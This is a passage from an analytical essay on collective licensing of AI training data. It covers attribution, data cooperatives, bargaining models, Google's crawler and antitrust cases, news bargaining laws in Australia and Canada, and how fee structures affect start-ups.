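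Google researchers ran a similar method in 2024 on an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole training set of about 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was still better at finding passages that stated the fact in question, while the influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. A collective would have to choose which kind of passage to pay for. A newspaper that broke a story might expect a royalty when a chatbot repeats it, even if the model learned the story mainly from other sites.

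STIM relies on attribution more than the other bodies do. Its licensees must use an approved provider that identifies which recordings and works influenced each generated song, and by how much. Songfox uses Sureel, a Swedish start-up. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* presents this attribution as a real-time audit. A limited catalogue makes attribution easier, and STIM could test Sureel's figures by retraining a small model without certain songs. Until someone runs such a test, the percentages are best understood as an agreed way of dividing money, not as a measurement of each song's causal influence.

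Because the method is so uncertain, it also matters who owns the tool. AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* reports that Warner Music Group has acquired Sureel. If that is correct, a large record company owns the tool that helps determine how much its competitors are paid.

For now, a collective could reasonably pay for retrieval based on the developer's logs and divide training money into fixed shares for each type of work. It could adjust those shares every few years using experiments on whole categories, such as all medical publishers, where the effects are large enough to measure.

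### People without copyright

People who want to be paid for their personal data usually cannot threaten a developer with an infringement suit, but they can still organize. Members of a data cooperative own and govern the body that pools their data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store copies of their health records and choose which research projects may use them. A data trust gives control to trustees, who have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people concerned. Organizations that already hold data can form a joint venture, as several American hospital groups did with Truveta. The hospitals own the company, which pools patient records after removing identifying details, and patients have no vote in it.

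The hospitals can withhold their records because they keep them on their own servers, but a cooperative of individuals often can't withhold its members' data because another company has it too. European law gives people the right to get a copy of much of the data they have provided to a company and move it elsewhere, but the company usually keeps its own copy. If a million drivers put their location histories into a cooperative that charges $10 for each, and the maker of their navigation app sells the same histories for $2 each, a developer will buy from the app maker.

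To bargain effectively, the cooperative would need a law that required the drivers' consent for the app's sale, and the drivers would have to let the cooperative decide when to give it. European law requires consent only in some cases. Companies can sometimes use personal data without it if they have a "legitimate interest". Meta relied on this in 2025 when it began training on European adults' public posts, though it let people object. A cooperative could help its members object together, but Meta could still use everyone else's posts.

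Even where consent is necessary, people can withdraw it at any time and cannot sign away their data protection rights. A cooperative therefore cannot stop a member from consenting to a rival's use or guarantee a developer that the data will remain available. This works like a rule that members may grant the cooperative only nonexclusive rights, and it gives developers a reason to pay less.

A cooperative that holds the only copy of its members' data can use technical control to replace some of the legal control it lacks. Members could use devices that send readings only to the cooperative's servers. A developer would send its training program to the cooperative and receive the trained model, but never the records. The cooperative would still have to check that the model had not memorized the records. Once it hands over a model or a copy of the data, its only real sanction may be to refuse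 future access.

A cooperative also needs members whose data is hard to replace. If 5 percent of a social network's users withdraw, a developer can train on the other 95 percent with little loss. But a developer working on a rare disease would have to negotiate with a cooperative that 800 of the 1,000 known patients had joined.

Such a cooperative would have a strong antitrust defence, like the pool of a million small websites. A joint venture of large hospitals would have a weaker one, closer to that of the five publishers with one negotiator.

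## Whether collective bargaining can restrain dominant developers

A collective can be lawful and still too weak to change how a large developer behaves. The idea that a collective could restrain such a firm goes back to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952). Galbraith noted that a few firms dominated many American industries, so competition among them could not be the only check on their power. He thought that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other. Workers facing a handful of steel companies formed a union, farmers formed cooperatives, and grocery chains grew large enough to make manufacturers cut their prices. Galbraith called this countervailing power, and he wanted governments to help groups too weak to organize alone.

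Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make a similar case for data. They note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Writers and researchers have still earned money because copyright, secrecy and the work of extracting insights from documents limited what others could take. AI does much of that work cheaply, so the gains from public information go mainly to whoever has the capital to exploit it. At the extreme, Vincent and his co-authors imagine a "capital singularity" in which very few actors control most of the money and information.

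Under the proposed remedy, journalists, scientists, artists and online communities would place their information with organizations they trust. These organizations would block training they had not agreed to and bargain over pay, reporting and permitted uses. The stated aim is to give sellers lasting market power. Because that invites antitrust suits, the proposal includes a request that regulators create a safe harbour, a rule listing conduct they will treat as legal. A footnote includes the caveat that organized sellers could themselves become a harmful cartel.

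Vincent and colleagues argue from the economics of information and give no example of bargaining that made a dominant firm less dominant. Their plan can work only if members can withhold their data, developers have no good replacement for it, the members stay together, and the higher fees reduce a developer's power rather than just take a share of its profit.

### What ten owners gain by bargaining together

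Suppose a developer's model is worth 60 with no licensed collections, 98 with nine and 100 with ten. Suppose also that the two sides of any negotiation split the gain from a deal evenly.

An owner who bargains alone must assume the other nine will sign. That owner's collection then adds 2, and the owner gets half of that, or 1. All ten owners are in the same position, so together they get 10. If they bargain as a group and can all refuse at once, the developer stands to lose 40, and the group gets half of that, or 2 for each owner.

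The collections are equally useful whether their owners bargain separately or as a group. When the collections are substitutes, the group earns more because the developer can no longer make the owners compete, and antitrust law protects that competition. When they are complements, the group might ask for less than separate owners would in total. Suppose the model is worth 100 with all ten collections but only 70 with nine. Each owner could claim half of the 30 difference, or 15. The ten claims would add up to 150, although the developer gains only 40 from all the collections together.

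The even split is an assumption, and a newspaper that needs cash this year may settle for much less than half. If the developer kept three-quarters of the gain, the group would get 10 and separate owners would get 5 in total. Bargaining together would still double the owners' income, but it would not give them as much bargaining power as the developer.

These figures also assume that the developer needs permission. Suppose instead that it can train on all ten collections without a licence, and that a court will later either approve the training or make the developer remove the collections. If the chance of approval is 80 percent, training without a licence is worth 92 on average (80 percent of 100 plus 20 percent of 60). A deal with the group then adds only 8, of which the group gets 4.

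| Chance that unlicensed training is lawful | Developer's expected value without a deal | Group's fee | Ten separate owners' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 92 | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The owners' income depends more on how American courts rule on fair use than on whether the owners organize. Ten separate owners who are certain to have the right to refuse the use of their work earn more than a group whose copyright claim will probably fail.

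Damages could change this. Suppose a developer that loses in court can keep its model but has to pay the owners 100. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects to pay 20. Leaving legal costs aside, it would pay up to 20 for a licence, and the owners would accept no less. But the owners' bargaining power would then come from copyright law, not from withholding data. They may not need a permanent collective to bargain, since book authors obtained their settlement from Anthropic through a class action.

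A further problem for people selling personal data is that each sale also tells the buyer about other people, as Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors showed in *Too Much Data* (2022). Suppose two neighbours have such similar habits that either one's records reveal most of the other's. Each would want $10 for her records if the other kept hers private. But if her neighbour sells, she has already lost $9 worth of privacy, so she may as well sell the rest for $1. If each expects the other to sell, the buyer gets both sets of records for $2, although the neighbours lose privacy worth $20.

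In Acemoglu's model, competition between buyers does not correct the low price. Two neighbours who could refuse together would ask for at least $20. But the effect that lowers the price also weakens a group that leaves people out, because a developer can learn about its members from everyone else. The model concerns privacy, not copyright, but newspapers face a similar problem because a fact that one reports soon appears in the others.

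### Why a publisher may be unable to refuse Google

A publisher can block OpenAI's training crawler without losing search traffic, and most major news publishers do, according to survey data cited by Jing (2026) in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*. But Google, which handles 89.2 percent of general search queries, uses the same crawlers to index pages for search and to collect material for its AI models, according to Singh (2026) in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*. A publisher that blocks those crawlers disappears from Google's search results.

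Suppose a newspaper earns $1 million a year, $400,000 of it from readers who arrive through Google. If a licence for AI use would bring in $50,000, the newspaper would be foolish to block Google in order to get the licence, and Google knows this.

In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a setting in a site's robots.txt file that was supposed to let publishers opt out of AI training while staying in search. Jing reports that evidence from the government's search monopoly trial showed that Google applied the setting to products from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, but still used the publishers' pages for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google had also considered and rejected finer controls, such as letting a publisher allow training but not retrieval. According to its internal documents, honouring every opt-out would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion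 training tokens.

Jing concludes that Google gets free material that its competitors must negotiate for. This is a serious problem for a collective that hopes to restrain dominant developers, because if it can withhold its members' work from every developer except Google, only Google's rivals will pay its fees.

AI Overviews may also make search traffic less valuable to publishers. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. Some of that gap may arise because summaries appear for questions that a short answer can settle. The paper also cites an analyst who thinks the damage to traffic is overstated, because Google already showed excerpts for most of the searches that now get an AI Overview.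 But even a publisher that has lost half its clicks would lose the rest if it left Google Search.

In June 2026, the British competition authority required Google to give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from AI training and retrieval. An essay in The Sling, an American antitrust publication, objects that the remedy regulates how Google takes content but does not stop Google from taking it. The International Center for Law & Economics also criticizes such interventions, but argues that competition law cannot guarantee payment whenever AI summaries reduce a publisher's traffic.

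In the example with ten owners, a right to refuse gives each owner a fee of 1 but does not produce the group's fee of 20. To get that fee, the owners would have to use the new controls together, and an agreement to do so might be an illegal boycott.

### The suits against Google

American publishers tried to solve the same problem through antitrust suits. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally monopolized search, dismissed three of them in 2026.

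Two small newspaper companies brought the first case. They argued that Google's monopoly let it take their articles without paying, for AI and for the features at the top of its search results. Mehta dismissed the case on 20 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026), largely because the newspapers lacked antitrust standing, the right to sue over this kind of harm.

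In *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, newspapers argued that they were Google's suppliers. Judge Mehta answered that the lack of competition was in search, where it hurt people who use search engines and companies that run them. He reasoned that the newspapers supplied an input to that market, but their losses were in publishing, a separate market. The newspapers also argued that they were buyers of search traffic. Mehta found that they had not agreed to buy anything and had only put their pages online in the hope that people would click.

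The claim that Google monopolized online news failed too. The newspapers put Google's share at 66 percent by counting every visit to Google and YouTube, whatever the visitor was looking for. Mehta called this method "utterly fanciful" because it counted people watching old music videos as news readers.

The other two plaintiffs were Chegg, an online education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September; Bryant (2026) reported the Penske dismissal in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. Chegg and Penske had alleged that Google traded search traffic for content, an arrangement called reciprocal dealing. Singh explains that reciprocal dealing requires each side to agree to buy from the other, and Google had never promised anyone traffic.

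They also alleged tying, in which a firm with power over one product requires customers who want it to take another product too. For the same reason, Mehta did not accept that Google had made traffic conditional on the use of content for AI. He also did not accept that search and AI Overviews were separate products. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

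Singh replies that future plaintiffs should describe Google as a buyer with monopsony power. Google acquires publishers' pages for both search indexing and AI, and a publisher that wants its pages indexed must also supply them for AI at no extra charge. The tie is then between two uses of the same pages, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that Google promised traffic or that AI Overviews are a separate product. Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google's monopoly as a seller of search and its power as a buyer of content are aspects of the same market power.

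This theory might also solve the problem of standing. In the newspapers' case, Mehta accepted that suppliers can sue when their buyers form a cartel to push down the price, because the suppliers are hurt in the market where they sell. But he also observed that Google generally pays nothing to crawl the web, in money or in traffic. A court might decide that Google buys nothing from publishers, so it has no price to push down. The publishers could answer that an extremely powerful buyer would pay a price of zero, and that other developers do pay for similar material. The second answer is better, though most of those payments cover archives or live feeds as well as permission to use public pages.

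Winning a tying case would not necessarily lead to fair payment. Singh and Scott Morton want courts to restore competitive conditions as well as end the tie, and they consider limited collective bargaining and court-set rates among the possible remedies.

### The bargaining position assumed in *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the European Union's Court of Justice also depends on whether publishers can refuse. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that retrieves news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges will rule later.

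Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the court not answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless thought that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, unless owners opt out by reserving their rights. He cautioned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

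He was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. In his view, Google may infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini bypasses an effective barrier, such as a paywall, to reach an article. It may also infringe them if an answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original, although anyone may use the facts. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against the copying.

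Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) stressed the part of the opinion about chatbot answers, but developers would also benefit considerably if the court adopts the whole opinion. A chatbot that reports the facts of a story in its own words, from a page without a barrier, would probably owe the publisher nothing. A collective of European publishers could charge for recognizable wording and for articles behind a paywall, but not for the news itself.

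Szpunar thought his reading left publishers in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Schrepel counted 34 of the opinion's 239 points as making claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar cited none of the five competition authorities that had examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020.

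Schrepel acknowledges that a missing citation does not make a claim false. His stronger objection is that the opinion contradicts itself. Eight points before the passage on bargaining, Szpunar accepts that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. He uses this to show that publishers who leave their sites open have not agreed to everything Google does with the content. Schrepel points out that the same fact makes it hard for a publisher to refuse. If one does refuse, the chatbot can base its answers on another publisher's content.

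Szpunar's claim fits a chatbot company that has no search engine of its own. A publisher loses little by blocking that company, although the company can often find the same news elsewhere. Schrepel is right about Google, at least where Google does not have to separate search from AI. But if every publisher refused at once, Google's search engine would lose its news as well. Whether Google would then pay depends on how badly it needs news, and large companies have reacted differently in earlier disputes over music and news.

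### How broadcasters and platforms managed without the sellers

ASCAP represented most of the popular songs in America when its licences with radio broadcasters expired at the end of 1940. It wanted to double its rates, but the broadcasters refused, and by then they had their own licensing organisation, BMI. On 1 January 1941 the NBC and CBS networks stopped playing ASCAP's music.

Radio stations replaced ASCAP's songs with BMI's growing catalogue, out-of-copyright songs, and country, blues and Latin American music, whose writers ASCAP had often neglected. They played Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", written in the 1850s, so often that it became a joke. The boycott lasted about ten months, and ASCAP settled for less than it had demanded. ASCAP had also accepted its consent decree that March, so the boycott was not the only pressure on it.

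When broadcasters boycotted ASCAP, listeners put up with other songs for most of a year, although stations would probably have called its catalogue irreplaceable beforehand. By the end, the broadcasters owned a permanent alternative, BMI. In Galbraith's terms, the buyers held the countervailing power. AI developers could respond to an expensive data collective in much the same way, by using public domain books, synthetic text, data from their own users and newly commissioned work. They would also have plenty of warning, because a collective takes years to recruit its members.

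Fan and colleagues' results suggest that developers could replace general news more easily than specialist medical text. A collective of medical publishers might therefore have more power over a developer than a much larger collective of newspapers.

More recent evidence comes from laws that made technology platforms bargain with news publishers. Australia passed the first in February 2021. It let the government designate platforms that would have to negotiate with publishers, individually or in groups. If they could not agree on a payment, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Facebook, now Meta, responded to the bill by blocking news in Australia for about a week, until the government agreed to amend it. Meta and Google then made deals with publishers, and the government never designated either company.

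Rod Sims, who headed the Australian competition authority at the time, estimated that Google and Meta paid news publishers more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Much of the money went to large companies such as News Corp, Nine and Seven West Media. The public broadcaster ABC and *Guardian Australia* also had deals with both platforms, but Meta refused to pay SBS, another public broadcaster, or the academic news site The Conversation. Some small publishers benefited from bargaining together. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, got permission from the competition authority to negotiate for its members and reached agreements with both companies.

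In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. That December the government announced a planned replacement, a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. A platform would owe the charge whether or not it carried news, so it could no longer escape payment by removing the articles.

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 had a similar aim. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August instead of paying. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, although the government had earlier estimated that it would owe about C$172 million. An organization set up by publishers and broadcasters distributes the money, mostly according to how many journalists each outlet employs. Private broadcasters can get at most 30 percent and the public broadcaster CBC at most 7 percent, which leaves at least 63 percent for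 newspapers and online outlets.

Meta's withdrawal hurt the publishers more than it hurt Meta. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, while people used the platforms about as much as before. Meta was also the distributor for many of the publishers, who had thought of themselves as its suppliers.

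Google has threatened to leave as well. It closed its news service in Spain for several years, and in Australia, Canada and California it tested removing news for a limited number of users. The newspapers that Mehta ruled against alleged that Google blocked news in all four places when lawmakers tried to make it pay, which overstates what it did outside Spain. Google presumably paid in Canada because a search engine is noticeably worse without news, while a social network can show its users something else.

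The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about current events has a choice similar to a search engine's. It might pay a national group of publishers, or it might decline to answer questions about that country's news and see whether customers complain. Threatening to withdraw is less effective for a developer that has already trained on the publishers' work, because if the training infringed copyright, the developer would still face claims for that past use. Meta had no such claims to settle when it removed links from its feeds.

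### Paying members to break ranks

A developer can avoid paying a collective's full fee by signing up enough of its members separately. In the example with ten owners, each gets 2 from the group's fee of 20. Suppose the developer offers five of them 2.2 each, or 11 in total, to license separately, and its model is worth 90 with those five collections and 100 with all ten. The other five now add only 10 and can get half of that, or 5. The developer pays 16 instead of 20, the five who left earn slightly more than before, and those who stayed get 1 each instead of 2.

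An owner who expects others to leave a collective has an incentive to leave first. Broadcasters exploited this incentive before the 1941 boycott, when they persuaded Edward B. Marks, an established music publisher, to move its catalogue from ASCAP to BMI. Australia's large publishers likewise made their own deals and had no obligation to hold out for the small ones.

A collective's best antitrust defence is to hold only nonexclusive rights, but this also lets a developer negotiate with members one at a time. Exclusive rights would keep the members bargaining together but weaken that defence. Month-to-month membership helps the Internet Licensing Collective recruit, but it would make a long dispute with a developer difficult to win.

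Early deals can also weaken the bargaining position of owners who negotiate later. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and contract structures now emerging will be hard to change once they become normal. If the first five owners accept 2.2 each, a judge or arbitrator might later treat 2.2 as the market rate, even though the developer paid it partly to break up the group.

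Paying a larger share to the members a developer most wants to sign might keep them in the collective, but the money would come from the small owners, who have the most to gain from collective bargaining.

### Whether higher fees make a developer less powerful

Even if the collective wins a large fee, the public may not benefit. The economist George Stigler, one of Galbraith's critics, asked in 1954 why two powerful organizations that face each other should pass any gains on to customers instead of dividing them. The grocery chains in Galbraith's example cut their prices because they had to compete with other shops, but a dominant developer may not face such competition.

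In this example, a developer has no close competitors, and serving one more customer costs it nothing. Demand for its chatbot is Q = 12 − P, where Q is the number of subscriptions and P is the price of each. The developer earns the most, 36, by charging 6 and selling 6 subscriptions. The table compares the effects of two ways a collective could obtain 10 from the developer.

| Payment to the collective | Price to customers | Subscriptions sold | Collective receives | Developer keeps |
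|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Fixed fee of 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Royalty of 2 per subscription | 7 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

A fixed fee moves money from the developer to the owners without changing the price customers pay. A royalty on each subscription raises the cost of supplying it, so the developer raises its price and customers pay part of the royalty. Neither payment exposes the developer to more competition. A fixed fee might protect the developer by adding a cost that a smaller rival cannot afford.

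The transfer may still be worthwhile. Vincent and colleagues argue that people will produce less new information if they cannot earn from it, and that this will eventually harm AI systems too. A fee that keeps a local newspaper open does some good even if it leaves Google as powerful as before. This is a better argument for collective payment than the claim that it restrains developers, but it holds only if the money reaches people who produce something new. A fee divided by the size of old archives would do little to encourage new reporting.

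Other contract terms could restrain a developer more directly than price. A collective could demand reports on how the developer uses its members' work, or forbid particular uses, such as imitating a named journalist. It could refuse exclusive deals, so that no developer could keep an important source from competitors. Vincent and his co-authors also suggest that organizations holding unpublished data could use it to test AI systems, because a model cannot have memorized answers that were not in its training data. These tests would help outsiders judge what a powerful model can do, regardless of what its developer paid for training data.

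A collective's most direct answer to dominance is a licence that charges market leaders and is free for everyone else. If the largest developer has to pay 10 and its smaller competitors pay nothing, the collective shares in the leader's profit and also gives the competitors a cost advantage. The leader might respond by offering a few members more money or by training on similar material from elsewhere, so the licence would work best for data that is hard to replace. It would also need a clear definition of a market leader and a way to stop a small company from getting the data free and training a model for a large one.

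## Whether licensing shuts out smaller developers

Few collectives would charge only the market leaders and license their members' work free to everyone else. If small developers have to pay too, licensing might protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. Fees could be too high for a start-up, and negotiating a licence could cost it as much as it costs Google. Owners could license their work exclusively to one large developer, or give it better terms. Established developers could also keep the benefit of models they trained before anyone expected payment. A collective licence would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

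### Why a large developer might want to pay

OpenAI defends its training as fair use while paying publishers for data. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, suggest that paying can make sense even for a developer that expects to win in court. Each deal helps create a market for licences, which makes it harder for the next developer to claim fair use. The established developer has already trained without paying and can afford fees that a start-up can't. As a precedent, Lemley and Noti-Victor cite music streaming services, which for almost a decade paid some royalties that they arguably did not owe. Congress then made the payments mandatory with little controversy.

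Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that intent is hard to prove, since a developer may sign a deal simply to reduce its legal risk. They argue that courts should examine how settlements affect competitors, and give existing deals little weight when deciding whether training is fair use.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent hurts a start-up only if someone sues the start-up. Suing a four-person start-up costs the plaintiff about as much as suing a $100 billion company, but the start-up can't pay much if it loses. Jing notes that copyright owners have sued well-funded AI companies almost exclusively. Patent owners that make no products also prefer defendants with plenty of cash.

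Copyright owners do sometimes sue small companies. Thomson Reuters sued the start-up ROSS, which closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the case. Jing expects investors to worry less once they see that owners leave small companies alone, but investors want start-ups to grow, and owners have more reason to sue a start-up once it succeeds.

Jing also warns that a collective could make small developers worth pursuing. If a suit would cost a publisher $3 million and a start-up could pay at most $500,000, the publisher would not sue. A collective that could bring a standard claim at a cost of $50,000 probably would. The collective might therefore expose start-ups to claims they would otherwise escape, unless it also offered them a licence they could afford.

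### What different fees would cost

OpenAI's deal with News Corp averages about $50 million a year. Suppose a pool offers its catalogue to two developers, one with yearly revenue of $20 billion and the other with $20 million.

| Yearly fee | Larger developer pays | Share of its revenue | Smaller developer pays | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $50 million | $50 million | 0.25% | $50 million | 250% |
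| 1% of revenue | $200 million | 1% | $200,000 | 1% |
| 1%, minimum $1 million | $200 million | 1% | $1 million | 5% |
| 1%, maximum $50 million | $50 million | 0.25% | $200,000 | 1% |
| 1% of revenue above $100 million | $199 million | just under 1% | nothing | 0% |

The flat fee would shut out the smaller developer. The plain 1 percent fee would raise twice as much in total and leave the smaller developer with a manageable bill. A large buyer would probably ask for a cap on its fee, and would then pay a lower percentage than its small competitors.

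The same percentage fee can be harder for a smaller developer to pay. If the smaller developer spends $25 million to earn its $20 million, it has to raise the $200,000 from investors, while a profitable competitor can pay out of earnings. Fees from separate pools also add up, so thirty pools that each charged 1 percent would take 30 percent of each developer's revenue.

Collectives have reason to charge minimum fees, because even a developer with hardly any sales uses the catalogue and costs money to serve. GEMA's licence for music generators includes a minimum. But if ten pools each charged a minimum of $1 million, they would take half of the smaller developer's $20 million revenue, and a start-up with no sales would owe the same $10 million. A pool could instead set the minimum at the cost of handling a contract, perhaps a few thousand dollars, and collect more if the company grows. The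 owners would lose little if the company failed, because supplying one more copy costs them almost nothing.

Neither kind of fee suits open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that others can download and run the models. A share of revenue may raise nothing from them, and a flat fee could stop a university from releasing a model at all. A pool could try to charge the companies that earn money by running the model, but it would have to find them and decide what they owe for a version that somebody has modified or merged with another model. Those companies may never have copied the members' works, so their duty to pay might have to come from the terms on which the developer releases the model.

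Meta's terms for its Llama models show how a size limit could work. They add special licensing requirements only for companies with more than 700 million active users, according to Abbott and Marar in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* Meta would not need a free licence from a pool even if it gave Llama away, because it earns its money elsewhere and released the models partly to attract developers to its platforms. A pool should therefore consider the whole company's revenue before waiving a fee.

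Developers can also train in countries that require no licence. Martens (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy*, thought that some might move to do so. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this by requiring developers that offer models in Europe to comply with EU copyright law, but Martens warned that they might keep their best models out of Europe instead. National copyright law has limited reach. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim in its British case against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. One speaker at a conference written up by the law professor Tushnet argued that no national licensing scheme could stop developers from moving their training to countries with looser rules.

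A company with data centres on several continents can move its training abroad more easily than a start-up can. But a start-up can download a foreign open-weight model and adapt it without paying for the text used to train it. An American licensing requirement would therefore be hardest on start-ups that train their own large models in America.

### Exclusive and preferential deals

García argues that exclusive licences are building "data moats" around the largest developers. As AI-generated text fills the web, archives from before about 2022 become more valuable, and start-ups that cannot buy them will build worse models. García also describes a loop in which a company attracts users with exclusive films or articles, improves its AI with data about those users, and uses the AI to attract more users.

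García's examples are OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and Amazon's deal with the *New York Times*. All four owners have also licensed their material to other AI companies. Reddit licensed its data to both Google and OpenAI within a few months in 2024. News Corp has a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Condé Nast, which is not one of García's examples, had licensed to OpenAI before its deal with Meta. The Associated Press signed with Anthropic in November 2026, and the *Times* has a $100 million arrangement with Google, The Media Copilot reports.

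News Corp's deal with Meta came almost two years after its deal with OpenAI, so the OpenAI deal could have been exclusive at first. But Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, reviewed the public information about such deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare".

Owners of training data have a good reason to sell it to more than one developer. Suppose an archive is worth $50 million a year to each of three large developers. The owner could earn up to $150 million a year by selling to all three, so a developer that wanted the archive to itself would have to pay more than $150 million. If the only other buyers are ten start-ups that can pay $100,000 each, the owner gives up $1 million by excluding them. Repeated sales to large developers are therefore weak evidence that a start-up could buy the same archive.

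A deal can also favour a large developer without being exclusive. Radsch lists licences tied to a particular cloud service, payment in AI credits, and secrecy clauses that keep owners from comparing terms. Peukert, an economist writing in *ProMarket* in November 2025, adds volume discounts and early access. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, which left Google as the only search engine with access to the site.

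Paying partly in credits can give a developer a considerable advantage. Suppose an owner accepts $30 million in cash and $20 million in credits that cost the developer $5 million to provide. The developer has bought a $50 million licence for $35 million, while a start-up with no credits to offer must pay $50 million in cash. A pool could prevent much of this by publishing one set of terms and accepting only money. But it could not stop its members from offering large developers better terms in separate deals, because its antitrust defence depends on members' freedom to license separately.

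### The cost of many negotiations

Peukert argues that one-to-one deals concentrate both sides of the market, because only large developers can afford the staff to negotiate, audit and integrate dozens of licences, and those developers will deal only with large publishers. He would replace the separate deals with a standard licence open to every qualified developer, with larger developers paying more of the total.

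Defenders of direct licensing think the number of contracts is manageable. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the American publishers' association, cites a study of three collections of web text. Fifteen publishing groups accounted for roughly 10 to 13 percent of the web addresses examined. The association has only about 110 members.

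If each negotiation costs $200,000, fifteen contracts would cost $3 million. That is 0.015 percent of the larger developer's revenue in the earlier example, but 15 percent of the smaller one's, before any licence fees. A single contract with a pool would reduce the smaller developer's negotiation costs to 1 percent of revenue. This is the strongest reason to think that collective licensing would help small developers, provided that the alternative is direct licensing. If developers could lawfully copy the data for free, the pool would add a cost.

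Stratton argues that developers can afford to pay, citing the trillion-dollar values of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner. He also quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which conceded that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to pay. In the same sentence, the firm warned that "smaller, more agile startups will be shut out". Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and would benefit from free data, so its warning deserves some skepticism, but the value of the largest companies doesn't show that start-ups can pay.

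The fifteen groups would also leave almost nine-tenths of the addresses without a licence. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that no set of deals could fill the gap. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3, and the text would still lack the variety that a general model needs. Sag also thinks an ASCAP for language models would not help. ASCAP knows which songs people play and does not send a deposit of less than $1 or a cheque for less than $100. A collective for the whole web could not trace which works mattered, so it would have to pay them all equally. If it collected $1 billion for 10 billion works, each would earn ten cents. Sag concludes that only large owners would ever be paid.

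That objection is convincing against paying for every forum post, but less so against a pool that pays whole websites or gives fixed shares to classes of owner. A developer may not need everyone's permission either, since Fan and colleagues' small models did about as well without the sites that block AI crawlers. However, the remaining 92 percent of the text was not licensed. Its owners had only not blocked the crawlers, so the experiment is better evidence for letting owners opt out than for requiring a licence for every page. Under a strict licensing rule, a start-up might be unable to assemble enough legal text at any price.

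### The head start of earlier models

If developers had to pay for training data, established ones might be able to keep what they built before the rule took effect. They also have data that outsiders cannot easily get. Carrier and Slater (2025) point out in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that Google has already scanned 40 million books, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Google and Meta can also train on what more than a billion people post on each of their largest platforms, because the terms of service allow it. Carrier and Slater conclude that compulsory payment would let such companies "pull up the ladder".

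The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) counters that data is expensive even without licence fees. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning books, and hired a former manager of Google's scanning project to run the work. Drawing on Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy* (2026), Copyhype argues that weak property rights favour large integrated companies, because if nobody can sell datasets, only companies that can fund them from another business will make them.

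Licensing could plausibly help smaller developers obtain scanned books and newly commissioned material. A specialist could prepare a collection once and sell it to twenty start-ups, none of which could have afforded to make it alone. Licensing is much less likely to help with ordinary web pages, because start-ups would be paying a fee for material they can already download for almost nothing.

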